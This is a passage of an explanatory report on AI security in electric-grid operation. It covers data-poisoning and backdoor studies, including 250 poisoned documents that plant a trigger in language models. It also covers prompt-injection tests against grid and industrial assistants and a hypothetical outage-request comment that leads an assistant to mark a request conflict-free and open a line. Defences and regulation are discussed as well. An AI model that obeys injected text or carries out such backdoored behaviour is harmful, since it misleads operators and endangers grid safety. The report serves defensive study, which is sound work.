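Two anomaly detectors did no better than chance at finding the poisoned data. But the attacker needs access to the training data and, later, to the recent readings that must carry the trigger. An attacker who can alter those readings could also try the run-time attacks on forecasts, which need no poisoning. Chen and colleagues found that their backdoor did more damage than a run-time attack, but they used a different forecasting model for each, so the difference may be partly due to the models. They don't state what share of the training samples they poisoned.

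In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) trained a detector to recognise voltage faults on a simulated 123-node network and planted a backdoor that makes it report a fault as normal operation. They report that the attack succeeded with 10 percent of the training samples poisoned and was more successful with larger shares. Accuracy on clean data fell from 87 to 84 percent. Their attacker also takes part in the training process, which would normally require an insider or a compromised supplier.

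### The 250-document experiment

Utilities usually get their large language models from developers, who train them largely on text from the public web. A utility may then fine-tune the model (train it further) on its own procedures and reports. Poisoned data can enter at either stage. Retrieving a hostile document while answering a question exposes an assistant to prompt injection, which is a separate problem from poisoned training data.

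Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would need more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the training text. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

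"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes an experiment on 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

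A developer would be unlikely to find the 250 poisoned documents by sampling. If documents average 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the largest model's 260 billion training tokens amount to 260 million documents. A random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1 percent chance of including even one poisoned document.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For Llama, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This result may be more relevant to utilities, because it suggests that a large archive of genuine procedures would not protect a model from a few poisoned ones supplied by a contractor.

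The 250-document result has limits. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is harmless and obvious, so control-room operators would stop using the assistant. A backdoor that changed one breaker number in one substation's procedure would be much more dangerous, but Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. The largest models they tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

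### Telling sabotage from accidents

Utilities encounter ordinary bad data far more often than sabotage. Yue, Hong and Wang (2019), in *Descriptive analytics based anomaly detection for cybersecure load forecasting*, write that data quality is a big challenge in practice and that academic research underestimates it. Meters get stuck on one value, blackouts are recorded as low demand, and the autumn clock change produces two readings for the same hour. The wrong inputs to ERCOT's pricing software are a real example of ordinary bad data. Investigators of the attacks in Ukraine and Poland did not report any poisoned training data.

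Accidental errors usually have a cause that staff can trace, such as a replaced meter or a software update. Sabotage is more likely to affect the hours or places where a wrong forecast does the most damage. Staff can act before they know which it is, because the first steps are the same. They stop automatic retraining, return to an earlier model and set the suspect records aside.

### What each defence catches

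| Defence | A few wildly wrong records | A slow bias in one meter | A backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data provenance | Catches edits made after the reading left the meter | Misses it if the meter itself is wrong | Catches altered records and unapproved sources |
| Robust training | Limits their influence | Misses it | Often misses it |
| Fixed, trusted test set | Catches serious damage | Catches it, but also flags real growth in demand | Misses it unless the set contains the trigger |
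| Earlier model versions | Restore a clean model | Restore one if a version predates the bias | Restore one if a version predates the backdoor |

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from and who has changed it since. In a 2023 brief on AI and utility security, EPRI recommends tracking provenance for all data, checking the suppliers of external data, and checking the integrity of internal data. Provenance also makes accidental data errors easier to fix, since staff who find a faulty meter can remove all its readings. When a utility buys a language model, only the developer can keep this record for the original training text.

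Robust training reduces the influence of unusual records, for example by penalising large errors less heavily than ordinary least squares does. It works best when bad records are few and stand out. It can also discard good data, such as readings from an unusually severe heatwave, because they look like outliers.

A trusted test set is old data that staff have checked carefully and the retraining software cannot change. In the substation example, a model tested on readings from before the bias would show an error of about 17 megawatts. A new factory would produce the same result, so staff have to investigate before rejecting the model. They also have to add new, independently checked data from time to time, or the test will favour outdated models.

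Small losses of accuracy are easy to miss. The drop from 87 to 84 percent in Jean and Kuniyilh's detector would be six cases in a test set of 200, which could be due to chance. A utility would also have no clean model for comparison unless it had kept one.

Earlier model versions provide both that comparison and a fallback. A utility that kept only the last three monthly models could not undo the 40-week bias, because all three would have learned from it. It therefore needs some much older versions, along with their training data, so that it can remove the bad records and retrain. The old model will have missed recent changes in demand, so staff may need to hold extra reserve while it is in use.

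## Prompt injection against language-model assistants

Prompt injection requires only that a trained model read the attacker's text, whereas poisoning requires access to the training data. Going back to an earlier version of the model therefore doesn't help. In a utility, the text could be a comment on an outage request or a paragraph in a manual. Nobody appears to have published a test of prompt injection on an assistant that a grid operator or utility actually uses. The evidence comes from simulated grids, a simulated nuclear control room and sample documents.

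### Why a model can't separate instructions from data

Older software had a similar weakness, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website pasted a visitor's entry straight into a query, the visitor could type a command and the database would run it. Developers fixed this by sending the query and the entry separately, so the database never treats the entry as a command.

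David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models may never get a fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection. A model predicts the next token from everything in its input, and nothing in that calculation separates instructions from data. Developers can train a model to prioritize their instructions, or they can label untrusted text, but the model processes the labels as more tokens. These measures make attacks less likely to work but don't rule them out.

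Genuine grid documents make the problem harder because they are full of instructions. A comment on an outage request may tell staff to keep a breaker open until the crew calls in. The assistant has to pass that instruction on, and sometimes take it into account, so it can't ignore every command in a document.

Direct injection into a control-room assistant requires an insider or a stolen password. The attacker's likely aim is to obtain data that the assistant can read but the user is not allowed to see.

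Indirect injection needs no such access. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) lists equipment descriptions, vendor documents, tickets and alarm notes as possible routes. If the assistant can use tools, an injected instruction can affect not only its answer but also which tool the model chooses, the values it enters and how it interprets earlier results (*The Claws in Plain Sight*, 2026).

### The 2024 tests on grid tasks

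Li, Yang and Sun, who also worked on ConAML, ran an early test of both routes in *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (2024). They assumed that an outside attacker can alter text that reaches the model through a public channel and knows roughly what the model is for, but never sees its output. Their second attacker, usually an insider, can query the model and read its answers.

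Researchers asked five language models whether each of 423 news messages described an incident at a renewable energy site. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 were right 89 to 94 percent of the time. To test an outside attack, the researchers then added a short instruction to the end of each message telling the model what to answer. When the instruction was to answer "no", all five models missed every real incident. Their accuracy was still 52 percent, because "no" was the right answer for about half of the messages. When the instruction was to answer "yes", four models flagged nearly every message that described no incident, and Gemini 2.0 flagged nearly four in five.

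For the insider attack, the researchers gave the models data on electricity meters and told them to release only summaries. All five refused a plain request for the data in each of 100 trials. When the researchers worded the request more cleverly, all five disclosed everything in every trial.

These figures are a poor guide to the risk today because all five models are now old and the news-task instructions printed in the paper did not warn the model about hostile text.

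### Tests on newer models

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested three current Claude models on a simulated distribution network with 26 solar plants. The models had to decide whether groups of plants could increase their output without pushing the voltage above its limit. An attacker had falsified the plants' readings so that unsafe requests looked safe, but the models could also read customers' meters, which the attacker did not control.

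When the false readings were the only deception, the models checked the meters in most cases, and none of their decisions caused a violation. Xia then added a note with the claim that no check was necessary. Haiku 5.5, the cheapest of the three models, approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading 12 meters in the wrong places, and Opus 5.5 approved none. Xia ran each case only once, so Opus's true failure rate could still be almost 10 percent.

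Models seem to resist open commands better than false facts. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) put hostile text into industrial paperwork that models were converting into structured records. One task was to write maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes. The attacks succeeded in 65 percent of 3,000 trials, and in 57 percent of those in which the text was inside the source document.

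Three small open-weight models failed in 84 to 90 percent of trials and GPT-4o in 56 percent. A Claude Sonnet model, identified in the paper as version 4.6 in one place and 5 in another, failed in 11 percent. But when the injected instruction was to replace a true fact with a false one, the Claude model complied 45 percent of the time and GPT-4o every time. Watson and colleagues suggest that such a request looks like an ordinary correction. The documents were synthetic, and a program judged success by searching the output for telltale text.

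*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested attacks on agents built on four models. On average, the attacks succeeded in 79 percent of cases when the agent made a plan first and in 91 percent when it did not. They tended to succeed more often against the more capable models, which the paper attributes to those models' skill at following complex instructions.

An attacker may also be able to send several messages and adapt each to the previous response. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recorded 149 such attacks of up to ten messages each and replayed them against teams of language-model agents running a simulated nuclear plant. Depending on the model, between 8.7 and 12.1 percent of the attacks ended with the plant losing a critical safety function. No attack succeeded against all four models, but a third of them succeeded against at least one. A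 utility that changes its assistant's model therefore can't rely on tests of the old one, even if the two have similar failure rates.

### A hostile comment on an outage request

The harm from prompt injection depends on what the assistant can do. Suppose a hypothetical assistant reviews outage requests for the three parallel lines in the Seattle example, where one line is out for repair and the other two are near 70 percent of their limits. A contractor's request to take a second line out tomorrow includes an instruction in the comment field to mark the request as free of conflicts. The contractor, or someone with the contractor's password, may have written the instruction. Suppose the model follows it.

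If the assistant can only write a report, the report will list the request as free of conflicts, but the request will stay the same. The day-ahead study uses the equipment and dates in the request, so it can still reveal the overload. A reviewer who opens the request can also find the overload, and would probably notice the odd comment. But it's possible that nobody will open the request, because the report gives no reason to.

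If the assistant can change the record, it enters "no conflict" as the request's status. Other software may send requests with that status straight to approval without review. If the assistant also compares new requests with past ones, as Genie does, it may later treat the false entry as evidence that a similar outage is safe. A different comment could make the assistant change the equipment or the date, so the day-ahead study would test the wrong network. Staff can restore the record if the database keeps old versions, but someone has to notice the change before the outage starts.

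If the assistant can also issue switching orders for approved requests, it opens the second line at the scheduled time, even though the comment never mentioned a breaker. The remaining line then carries about 135 percent of its limit, and control-room operators have minutes to reduce the flow before the line disconnects.

### Trying to recognise hostile text

An input filter blocks or flags incoming text that shows signs of an attack. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. In Rafy's simulation, a random generator took the place of a misled language model and proposed 421 unsafe grid commands in 500 trials. A filter that looked for four visible signs of an attack let 210 of them through. It missed instructions in disguised wording and those inside a retrieved procedure.

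Even with a better filter, nearly all alerts would be false, as with detectors of rare defects. At RC West, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would hold up about seven genuine outage requests a day. An attacker can also keep rewording the injection. If a filter stops 99 percent of attempts and each wording has an independent chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 100 wordings has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one past the filter.

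Filters are still worth having because blocked attempts give a warning. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

Limits on an assistant's permissions are more dependable than filters because they work even when an attack goes unrecognised. If the assistant's database account is read-only, the database rejects every attempt to change a record, whatever text the assistant has read. Developers can also list and test every permission, but they can't anticipate every sentence an attacker might write. These limits don't stop a misled assistant from writing a false report.

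Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. David C recommends a simple way to apply this to language models, which is to give a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. A contractor can't mark their own request as free of conflicts, so an assistant that has read the contractor's comment shouldn't be able to mark it that way either. Least privilege would also have prevented the data leaks in the 2024 tests. If ordinary software had calculated the summaries and passed only those to the model, the model would have had no detailed data to disclose.

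In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) tested limits on what an assistant could do when connected to a model of the Greek transmission grid. The language model could only propose actions. Ordinary code compared each proposal with a list of nine permitted tools, three of which also needed an operator's approval.

In 590 runs, the main model proposed using a forbidden tool 15 times under attack, and the code blocked it every time. Across 1,416 runs with four small models, no forbidden tool ran and no action went ahead without required approval. Without the controls, the main model carried out the action in all 45 runs that should have waited for approval. However, only one of the 118 tasks hid an instruction in equipment descriptions, and the three tools that needed approval started simulations and forecasts, which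 are much less dangerous than switching.

Developers can also separate reading from acting. One model reads the contractor's comment and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the equipment and the date. A second program acts on the form and never sees the comment, so a command in the comment can't reach it. A false date can still get through, because the first model may copy it into the form. The form should have no field for conflicts, since a power-flow study can find conflicts from the equipment and dates.

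Human confirmation offers less protection if the person relies on the assistant's summary, because the hostile text may have influenced the summary too. It is safer for ordinary code to show the exact change, taken from the database. In the design by Mylonas and colleagues, each approval covers one tool with one set of values, works once and expires after five minutes by default. In their tests, a program played the operator and approved the proposals, so the results show that the software waits for approval, but not whether a person would refuse a bad request.

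A simulator can also check each action before it takes effect. *SiLR* (2026) reports that none of 60 attacks succeeded against agents whose actions had to pass such a check. Rafy's check stopped all 421 unsafe commands, but this result was guaranteed because the commands had been labeled unsafe using the same grid model as the check. When the lines' true ratings were 20 percent lower than the check assumed, the check let through 30 percent of unsafe actions.

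The check also needs data that the attacker can't alter. When Xia falsified the solar plants' readings, a simulator that used the same readings approved 95 percent of unsafe requests. A stricter check that also used four customers' meters approved 3 percent, though it rejected 22 percent of safe requests, all close to the voltage limit. It also blocked all three approvals that the injected note had caused. An attacker who designed the false data to evade this check got 20 percent of unsafe requests past it.

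## What security agencies and regulators ask of utilities that use AI

Few rules require utilities to limit what an AI tool can do or to check its proposals against independent data. The most detailed official advice is voluntary. On 3 December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published guidance on using AI in operational technology (OT). Their partners were the US National Security Agency, the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The guidance covers all critical infrastructure, not just electric grids.

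### Sending data out instead of letting the tool in

In their most specific technical advice, the agencies say they prefer "push-based" designs for supplying data to AI tools. In these designs, the control network sends data out, and the tool has no standing access to the network.

A maintenance model might need the temperature of every large transformer once a minute. With standing access, the model's server logs in to the SCADA archive and requests the readings, so anyone who takes over that server also has a working login to the control network. In a push design, a program inside the control network sends the readings to a server outside, and a firewall blocks any connection in the other direction. The strictest version uses a data diode, which has only a transmitter on the control network's side and only a receiver on the other, so no command can physically travel back.

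One-way flow protects the control network from the tool, but a diode doesn't stop falsified meter readings from reaching the tool. Bad advice from the tool can still affect the control network if a person acts on it. Some tools also have to return a result, such as a demand forecast that goes into scheduling software. A utility can limit that return path to a table of numbers and have ordinary software check its format and range.

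Data that leaves the control network can also leak. The agencies warn that network diagrams and equipment lists stay useful to attackers for years, and that readings used to train a model may remain in it. They advise utilities to specify in their contracts whether a vendor may train on their data, whether the product works without a constant internet connection, and whether the utility can turn off the AI features.

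### Fallback thresholds and human control

The agencies want utilities to test a tool outside production before using it, log its inputs and outputs, and set thresholds for reverting to a non-AI method. They don't suggest figures for the thresholds. For example, a utility might return to its older demand forecasting model when the average error over a day is twice the usual level, or as soon as a weather feed stops.

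A threshold like this works only if the utility can see the errors in time. That is easy for a forecast, but for an outage-review assistant the utility would first have to measure the miss rate by sampling. The fallback must also still work, and the agencies warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to operate equipment without it. They recommend training people to check the AI's output against other sensors.

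They also advise against letting AI control equipment without a person in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. For advisory tools, they suggest putting recommendations through engineers' existing change process. Human approval is a weaker safeguard when the approver has come to rely on the tool, as the experiments on automation bias showed.

Their firmest judgement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can hallucinate and may not be reliable enough for critical decisions. "Safety" here means physical safety. Deciding that a line is dead and a crew may touch it is clearly a safety decision, while looking up the procedure for checking that it's dead is not, though an assistant that returns the steps for the wrong substation could still get someone hurt. The judgement therefore doesn't rule out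 assistants such as Genie, but it doesn't settle how far staff may rely on what an assistant retrieves.

### The 15-minute test in North America

In North America, the binding cybersecurity rules for the transmission grid are NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards. NERC did not write them for AI, but they apply to a computer system according to the harm it could do, whatever software it runs.

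The main test is NERC's definition of a "BES cyber asset". BES stands for bulk electric system, which is roughly the transmission network and the larger power stations. A device meets the definition if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the system needs to operate reliably. The 15 minutes start when the device fails to act or acts wrongly, so the time an attacker spends preparing doesn't count. Utilities must also disregard redundancy when judging the harm, so a fallback probably doesn't exempt a tool.

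The table applies the test to the kinds of tool in the earlier sections. These are inferences from the definition, not NERC rulings.

| Tool | Could misuse harm the bulk system within 15 minutes? | Likely status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model that opens a transmission breaker by itself | Yes | Covered |
| Five-minute forecast that goes straight into generator dispatch | Probably | Probably covered |
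| Assistant that summarises live alarms | Possibly, if operators act on the summary in an emergency | Open to dispute |
| Assistant that reviews tomorrow's outages | Unlikely, because the outages start hours later | Probably not covered, though some of its data may be |
| Fault sensors on distribution lines | No, because these lines are generally not part of the bulk system | Not covered |

The alarm assistant is the hardest case. Control-room operators often have only 15 minutes to end a serious violation, and a summary that leaves out the critical alarm could delay them for that long, even though the tool seems harmless under the test because a person must act before anything changes on the grid.

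A device on the same protected network as a covered system has to meet many of the same requirements, even if it could do no harm itself. Utilities therefore have both a security reason and a compliance reason to run an AI tool on a separate network and send data out to it.

The duties for covered systems include controlling access, recording configuration changes, managing suppliers and planning for recovery. These duties are much lighter for systems that NERC classes as low-impact. In its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap*, which reviews whether the standards keep up with new risks, NERC (2026) found that most of the operational technology that runs the bulk system now falls outside the medium- and high-impact categories.

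That review covered AI, but AI hardly affected its outcome. In July 2025, NERC asked the industry to rank a list of security risks. Attacks on AI tools came 18th of the 21 risks shown in the *CIP Roadmap* slides (Buchanan, 2026), while supply-chain attacks came first and ransomware second. Of the 88 responses, 43 indicated fatigue with the number of risks, so the order near the bottom of the list may not mean much. To explain attacks on AI tools to respondents, NERC's *2025 Emerging Security Risks Survey Supplemental Information* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which poisoned data makes an autonomous voltage system switch transformer settings back and forth until customers lose power.

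None of the recommendations Buchanan lists is specific to AI. They include multi-factor authentication for remote access to low-impact systems and encryption for grid data on public networks. These priorities seem sensible given how the attackers got into the Polish wind and solar sites.

### Virtual machines and the cloud

Utilities usually get access to the largest language models through a cloud service, but the CIP standards make cloud use difficult for any tool that meets the 15-minute test. According to Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*, an industry blog post, the people who drafted the requirements never considered that a system might be off the utility's own site. For instance, a utility with a covered system must control and record physical access to the hardware. It can do this for a server in its control centre, but a cloud provider may move the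 same program between many servers in several buildings.

Utilities have more freedom to use the cloud for information than for control systems. A revised standard that took effect in January 2024 removed three provisions that had unintentionally kept protected grid information out of the cloud. In *Grid Transformation*, a compliance note from NERC's regional body for Texas, Mejia identifies two standards that apply to this information: one on protecting it and one on controlling access to it. A utility could therefore let a cloud-hosted assistant read network diagrams, as long as the utility controls who can see them, including the vendor's staff.

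NERC has struggled to write rules for running control systems in the cloud. Its drafting team spent January to August 2025 trying to fit the cloud into the existing standards, according to *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-party Cloud Services* (2026), a presentation from WECC, the western regional body. The team gave up because too many standards would have to change, and proposed a separate series instead. *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes this "100-series" as a parallel, more flexible set of rules for cloud and third-party systems. By July 2026, NERC had made the project a high priority, and the team was taking informal comments until 21 August.

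Rules for virtualisation are further along. Virtualisation lets one physical computer run several software versions of a computer. Developers often package AI tools this way so they are easier to move from a test system to a live one. The older CIP standards were written for systems installed on a particular device. In March, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, accepted 11 revised standards that allow virtualisation but don't require it (Order No. 919; FERC, 2026).

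The approval took effect on 26 May 2026. Utilities must comply from the start of the first quarter at least 24 months later, 1 July 2028, but may adopt the standards earlier if they notify their regional body. NERC submitted the standards in July 2024, so they will have taken almost four years to become mandatory. If the cloud standards take as long, control-room AI in the cloud will have no settled rules until the 2030s.

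FERC objected to the part of NERC's proposal that would apply fifteen requirements only "per system capability". A utility would be exempt from a requirement if it could show that its system was unable to comply. It would then choose its own equally effective protection, without asking or telling anyone in advance. NERC's example of such a system is a sealed "black box" device with few settings, a description that could also fit a vendor's AI appliance. FERC accepted the wording but ordered NERC to set criteria for using the exception, make utilities report each use, and send FERC anonymised totals every year.

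### Reconstructing what a tool read and did

Utilities must prove to auditors that they complied with the CIP standards, and must generally keep the evidence for three years. In an opinion article for Utility Dive, Swidey argues that AI tools will make this difficult. His example is CIP-015-1, a new standard that requires utilities to monitor traffic inside control networks from October 2028. Suppose a system records 10,000 events a day and an AI tool reduces them to 500 alerts. If an auditor later asks why the tool dismissed the other 9,500, "the model determined it" won't be an acceptable answer, and developers may have retrained the model several times by then.

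Swidey's company sells decision-making frameworks for AI, and he cites no audit in which this has happened. He may also overstate what auditors will ask for. CIP-015-1 requires utilities to have methods for detecting and evaluating unusual traffic, so a utility might satisfy it by documenting and testing its methods, without justifying every dismissal.

Still, a utility needs to be able to investigate mistakes whether or not an auditor asks. This is fairly easy for a conventional machine-learning model. If the utility stores each input and output, the alert threshold and the model version, it can rerun that version on the same input and normally get the same result. At two kilobytes per event, three years of Swidey's 10,000 daily events come to about 22 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Utilities also need to keep old versions of the model as a defence against data poisoning.

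Language models are harder to rerun. The agencies note that developers usually build some randomness into them, so the same question can produce different answers, and a vendor may have withdrawn the old model by the time anyone investigates. The utility therefore has to record what happened at the time:

- the question, the developer's instructions to the model, and the model's version and settings
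- the text of each passage the assistant retrieved, because the document may change later
- each database query or other tool call, with its result
- the answer, and the name of the person who accepted or rejected it

In the example of the contractor's outage request, such a log would show that the assistant read a comment containing an instruction and then changed the request's status to "no conflict". Without the log, staff would find only a wrong status. The agencies recommend giving the AI tool its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of people and other machines. If the assistant used a reviewer's account, the log would show that the reviewer had cleared the request.

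An attacker who takes over the assistant may try to erase the evidence, so the assistant's account should be able to add entries to the log but not change them. Swidey recommends cryptographic timestamps for the same reason. The log is also a target because it collects network details from many documents in one place.

A complete log shows what the tool read and did, but not why the model gave its answer. If staff later ask the model for its reasons, its reply is a new output that may not reflect how it reached the original answer. The agencies consider it an open question whether current techniques for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology. For most investigations, the sequence of events is probably enough. For example, if the log shows that an assistant retrieved the procedure for Northgate instead of Northfield, staff can fix the search without knowing what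 happened inside the model.

The evidence that Genie shows its reviewers would help an investigator months later only if the California ISO also stores it.

### Safety components under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

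For critical infrastructure, the Act's preamble narrows safety components to systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A model that detects a fallen wire and cuts the power would probably qualify. A demand forecast probably would not, because it is meant to keep the system running, even though a bad forecast can lead to load shedding. The preamble also excludes components used only for cybersecurity. Swidey's traffic monitor would therefore not be high-risk in Europe, although in North America it helps a utility meet a binding standard.

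The EU test depends on a tool's purpose, while the North American test depends on how quickly the tool could do harm. A model that warns a week ahead of a dangerous transformer fault could be a safety component under the EU test but fall outside NERC's 15-minute definition.

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and protect it against data poisoning and adversarial inputs. A utility that uses the system must assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it works, report serious incidents and keep the logs for at least six months. That may be too short, because a utility that deleted its logs after six months could not trace the 40-week meter bias in the data-poisoning example back to its start.

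These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for tools of this kind, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Systems already in use by the start date are largely exempt unless their developers later change the design significantly, which gives utilities some incentive to install tools before that date.

Britain has no equivalent law. In May 2025, Ofgem, the energy regulator, published guidance on the ethical use of AI. It sets out good practice on governance, risk and staff skills, and advises companies to match their controls to the risk of each use. The guidance adds no obligations, but energy companies remain bound by their licences and by the 2018 regulations on the security of network and information systems, whether or not they use AI.

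### New York and Connecticut ask for inventories

The CIP standards do not cover most distribution lines or any customer service, which state regulators mainly oversee in the United States. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report twice a year on their use of AI. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, officials called it one of the first efforts of its kind in the country. They want to know how utilities use AI and which types they use, such as machine learning or generative AI, and will use the answers to decide what further regulation is needed.

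Utilities have 60 days to file their first reports, which puts the deadline in mid-November. National Grid, which supplies part of the state, said it would provide the "inventory requested". An inventory would give the public more information than it has now, but it would not show how well the tools work. In later rounds, New York could ask for figures on problems such as false alarms and undetected failures, which are missing for PG&E's fault sensors.

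Connecticut is at an earlier stage. In October 2026, Attorney General William Tong and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman petitioned the state's Public Utilities Regulatory Authority to open an inquiry. Tong said the state knows that its utilities use AI, but the extent is not public. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* reports that the petition requests details of each system, including the level of human oversight, the rules for its use and any outside vendors. The petition covers customer service, metering and power-plant maintenance. Details on oversight could be more revealing than a list of products, since the harm an AI assistant can do depends on its permissions.

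### Whether compliance delays useful tools

Many in the industry worry that rules will keep out tools that would make the grid safer. NERC includes this concern, as "regulatory lag", among the risks in its survey. In its hypothetical case, a large utility cancels a cloud-based security product while it waits for guidance on the CIP standards, and an intruder then stays in its network undetected for more than 200 days. Respondents ranked this risk 20th, two places below attacks on AI tools.

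Compliance also costs money, though FERC's estimates are modest for a recent revision of the rules on low-impact systems. It expects each of 406 small companies to spend about $19,000 on implementation and $15,000 on paperwork over three years. Those rules are the lightest in the CIP series, so the figures are a poor guide to the cost of putting an AI tool inside a large control centre.

Coleman says savings from AI "cannot come at the expense of safety, reliability, or hard-fought consumer protections". NERC's roadmap favours targeted changes to the standards over new requirements across the board. The agencies' guidance says a utility should first check whether an established technology would do the job. If it would, delaying the AI version does little harm.

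The deployments in California and Britain suggest that regulation is often not the main cause of delay. The California ISO, which is subject to the CIP standards, put Genie into production about a year after the pilot was announced, by OATI's account. NESO is outside NERC's jurisdiction, yet Quartz Solar spent more than two years on a control-room screen before it entered routine operation.

The complaint is most convincing for cloud-hosted tools that would have to work in real time inside a control centre. The requirements there were written for hardware on the utility's own premises, and even a secure, well-run cloud service may be unable to meet them. The complaint is weaker for logging, which costs little and produces records the utility itself needs when somebody acts on an assistant's wrong answer.

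## How utilities decide that a pilot is ready for production

The rules on security and record-keeping set no minimum accuracy that an AI tool must reach before control-room staff rely on it. Each utility or grid operator decides when a tool is accurate enough, and few have published how they decide. PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, has been unusually open about its unsuccessful projects. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) gives an insider's account of them.

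### Why projects stalled at PJM

In 2019 PJM set up a team of volunteers who worked on machine learning alongside their normal jobs. One of their projects was to forecast net interchange, the balance of power flowing between PJM and its neighbours. A gradient-boosting model did exceptionally well at some of the connections, and PJM planned to put it into production. But nobody had the time to evaluate and maintain it, so PJM ended the project.

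Two other projects found anomalies that staff could not act on. After a company defaulted in PJM's market for financial transmission rights (contracts that protect traders against price differences between locations), the team built a detector for unusual bids. A bid could be unusual without any wrongdoing, and PJM had no procedure for following up on flagged bids. Changes in the market data also kept breaking the dashboards. The other detector showed disturbances in local demand as a storm crossed the region, but it gave no guidance on how to respond, and PJM discontinued it.

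The fourth project sorted outage tickets to find the few that involve switching on new equipment for the first time. PJM staff find these by reading every ticket, which is slow and error-prone. Gradient boosting again gave the best balance between false alarms and misses. However, each company's text had to be prepared separately, which took a lot of work and could have biased the results. PJM kept the manual process.

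Walter and colleagues do not blame poor test accuracy for any of these outcomes. If PJM had considered only accuracy, it would have approved the interchange model, and nobody would have maintained the forecast.

A method for planning emergency power cuts passed its tests, but staff at the grid operator PJM concluded that a control-room operator would have to verify each plan before sending it out. The method calculates how much load to shed and uses machine learning to suggest which local lines to disconnect. Researchers developed it after a windstorm in 2022, when PJM ordered a utility to cut off customers before the next failure could start a cascade. PJM's tools handle one failure and one overloaded line at a time, but the network already had 16 transmission outages.

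### What the published criteria have in common

Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026), of the US government's Idaho National Laboratory and the consultancy ScottMadden, set out a more formal procedure for utilities in *Cognito Framework Workbook*. A utility works through it from choosing a problem to choosing safeguards, with points at which it should stop if the answers are poor.

PJM, the California ISO and the Idaho workbook all start with a specific problem. Jones and colleagues give the example of outage scheduling that takes six hours of manual analysis against a target of two, because planners have to compare information from systems that are not connected. A utility can test whether a tool fixes that problem. The executives of one large utility had instead asked, roughly, for a tool that would "optimise outages", which can't be tested. When that utility worked through the procedure,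 it found that its data was scattered across several systems and that its planned tool relied on ChatGPT, which its company agreements did not allow. It switched to an approved service before anyone had written code.

They also agree on the need for good data, trained staff with enough time, and people who keep the final say. Marot, Bessa and colleagues wrote *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* for CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, after a survey of 109 people in 26 countries. They give a reason for keeping people in charge besides catching errors: with less human oversight, staff may come to understand less about how the AI's decisions affect the grid.

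Sources agree less on where to begin. PJM recommends starting with small productivity tools. It tested a chatbot that searches its public manuals and market rules, and after several months judged it imperfect but potentially very useful. Power Magazine's *Why AI Pilots Stall Without Operating Discipline*, a commentary by an executive at the consultancy Logic20/20, recommends starting close to the core business, with high-volume work that affects reliability or cost. A utility that does this learns sooner whether a tool works, but mistakes also do more harm. PJM's approach seems better for a utility that has never maintained a model.

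Khuhro reports that the California ISO learned to treat adoption, meaning daily use by control-room operators, as the milestone that matters. Daily use is good evidence that a tool is convenient but weaker evidence that it is safe, because operators with automation bias would also use it every day.

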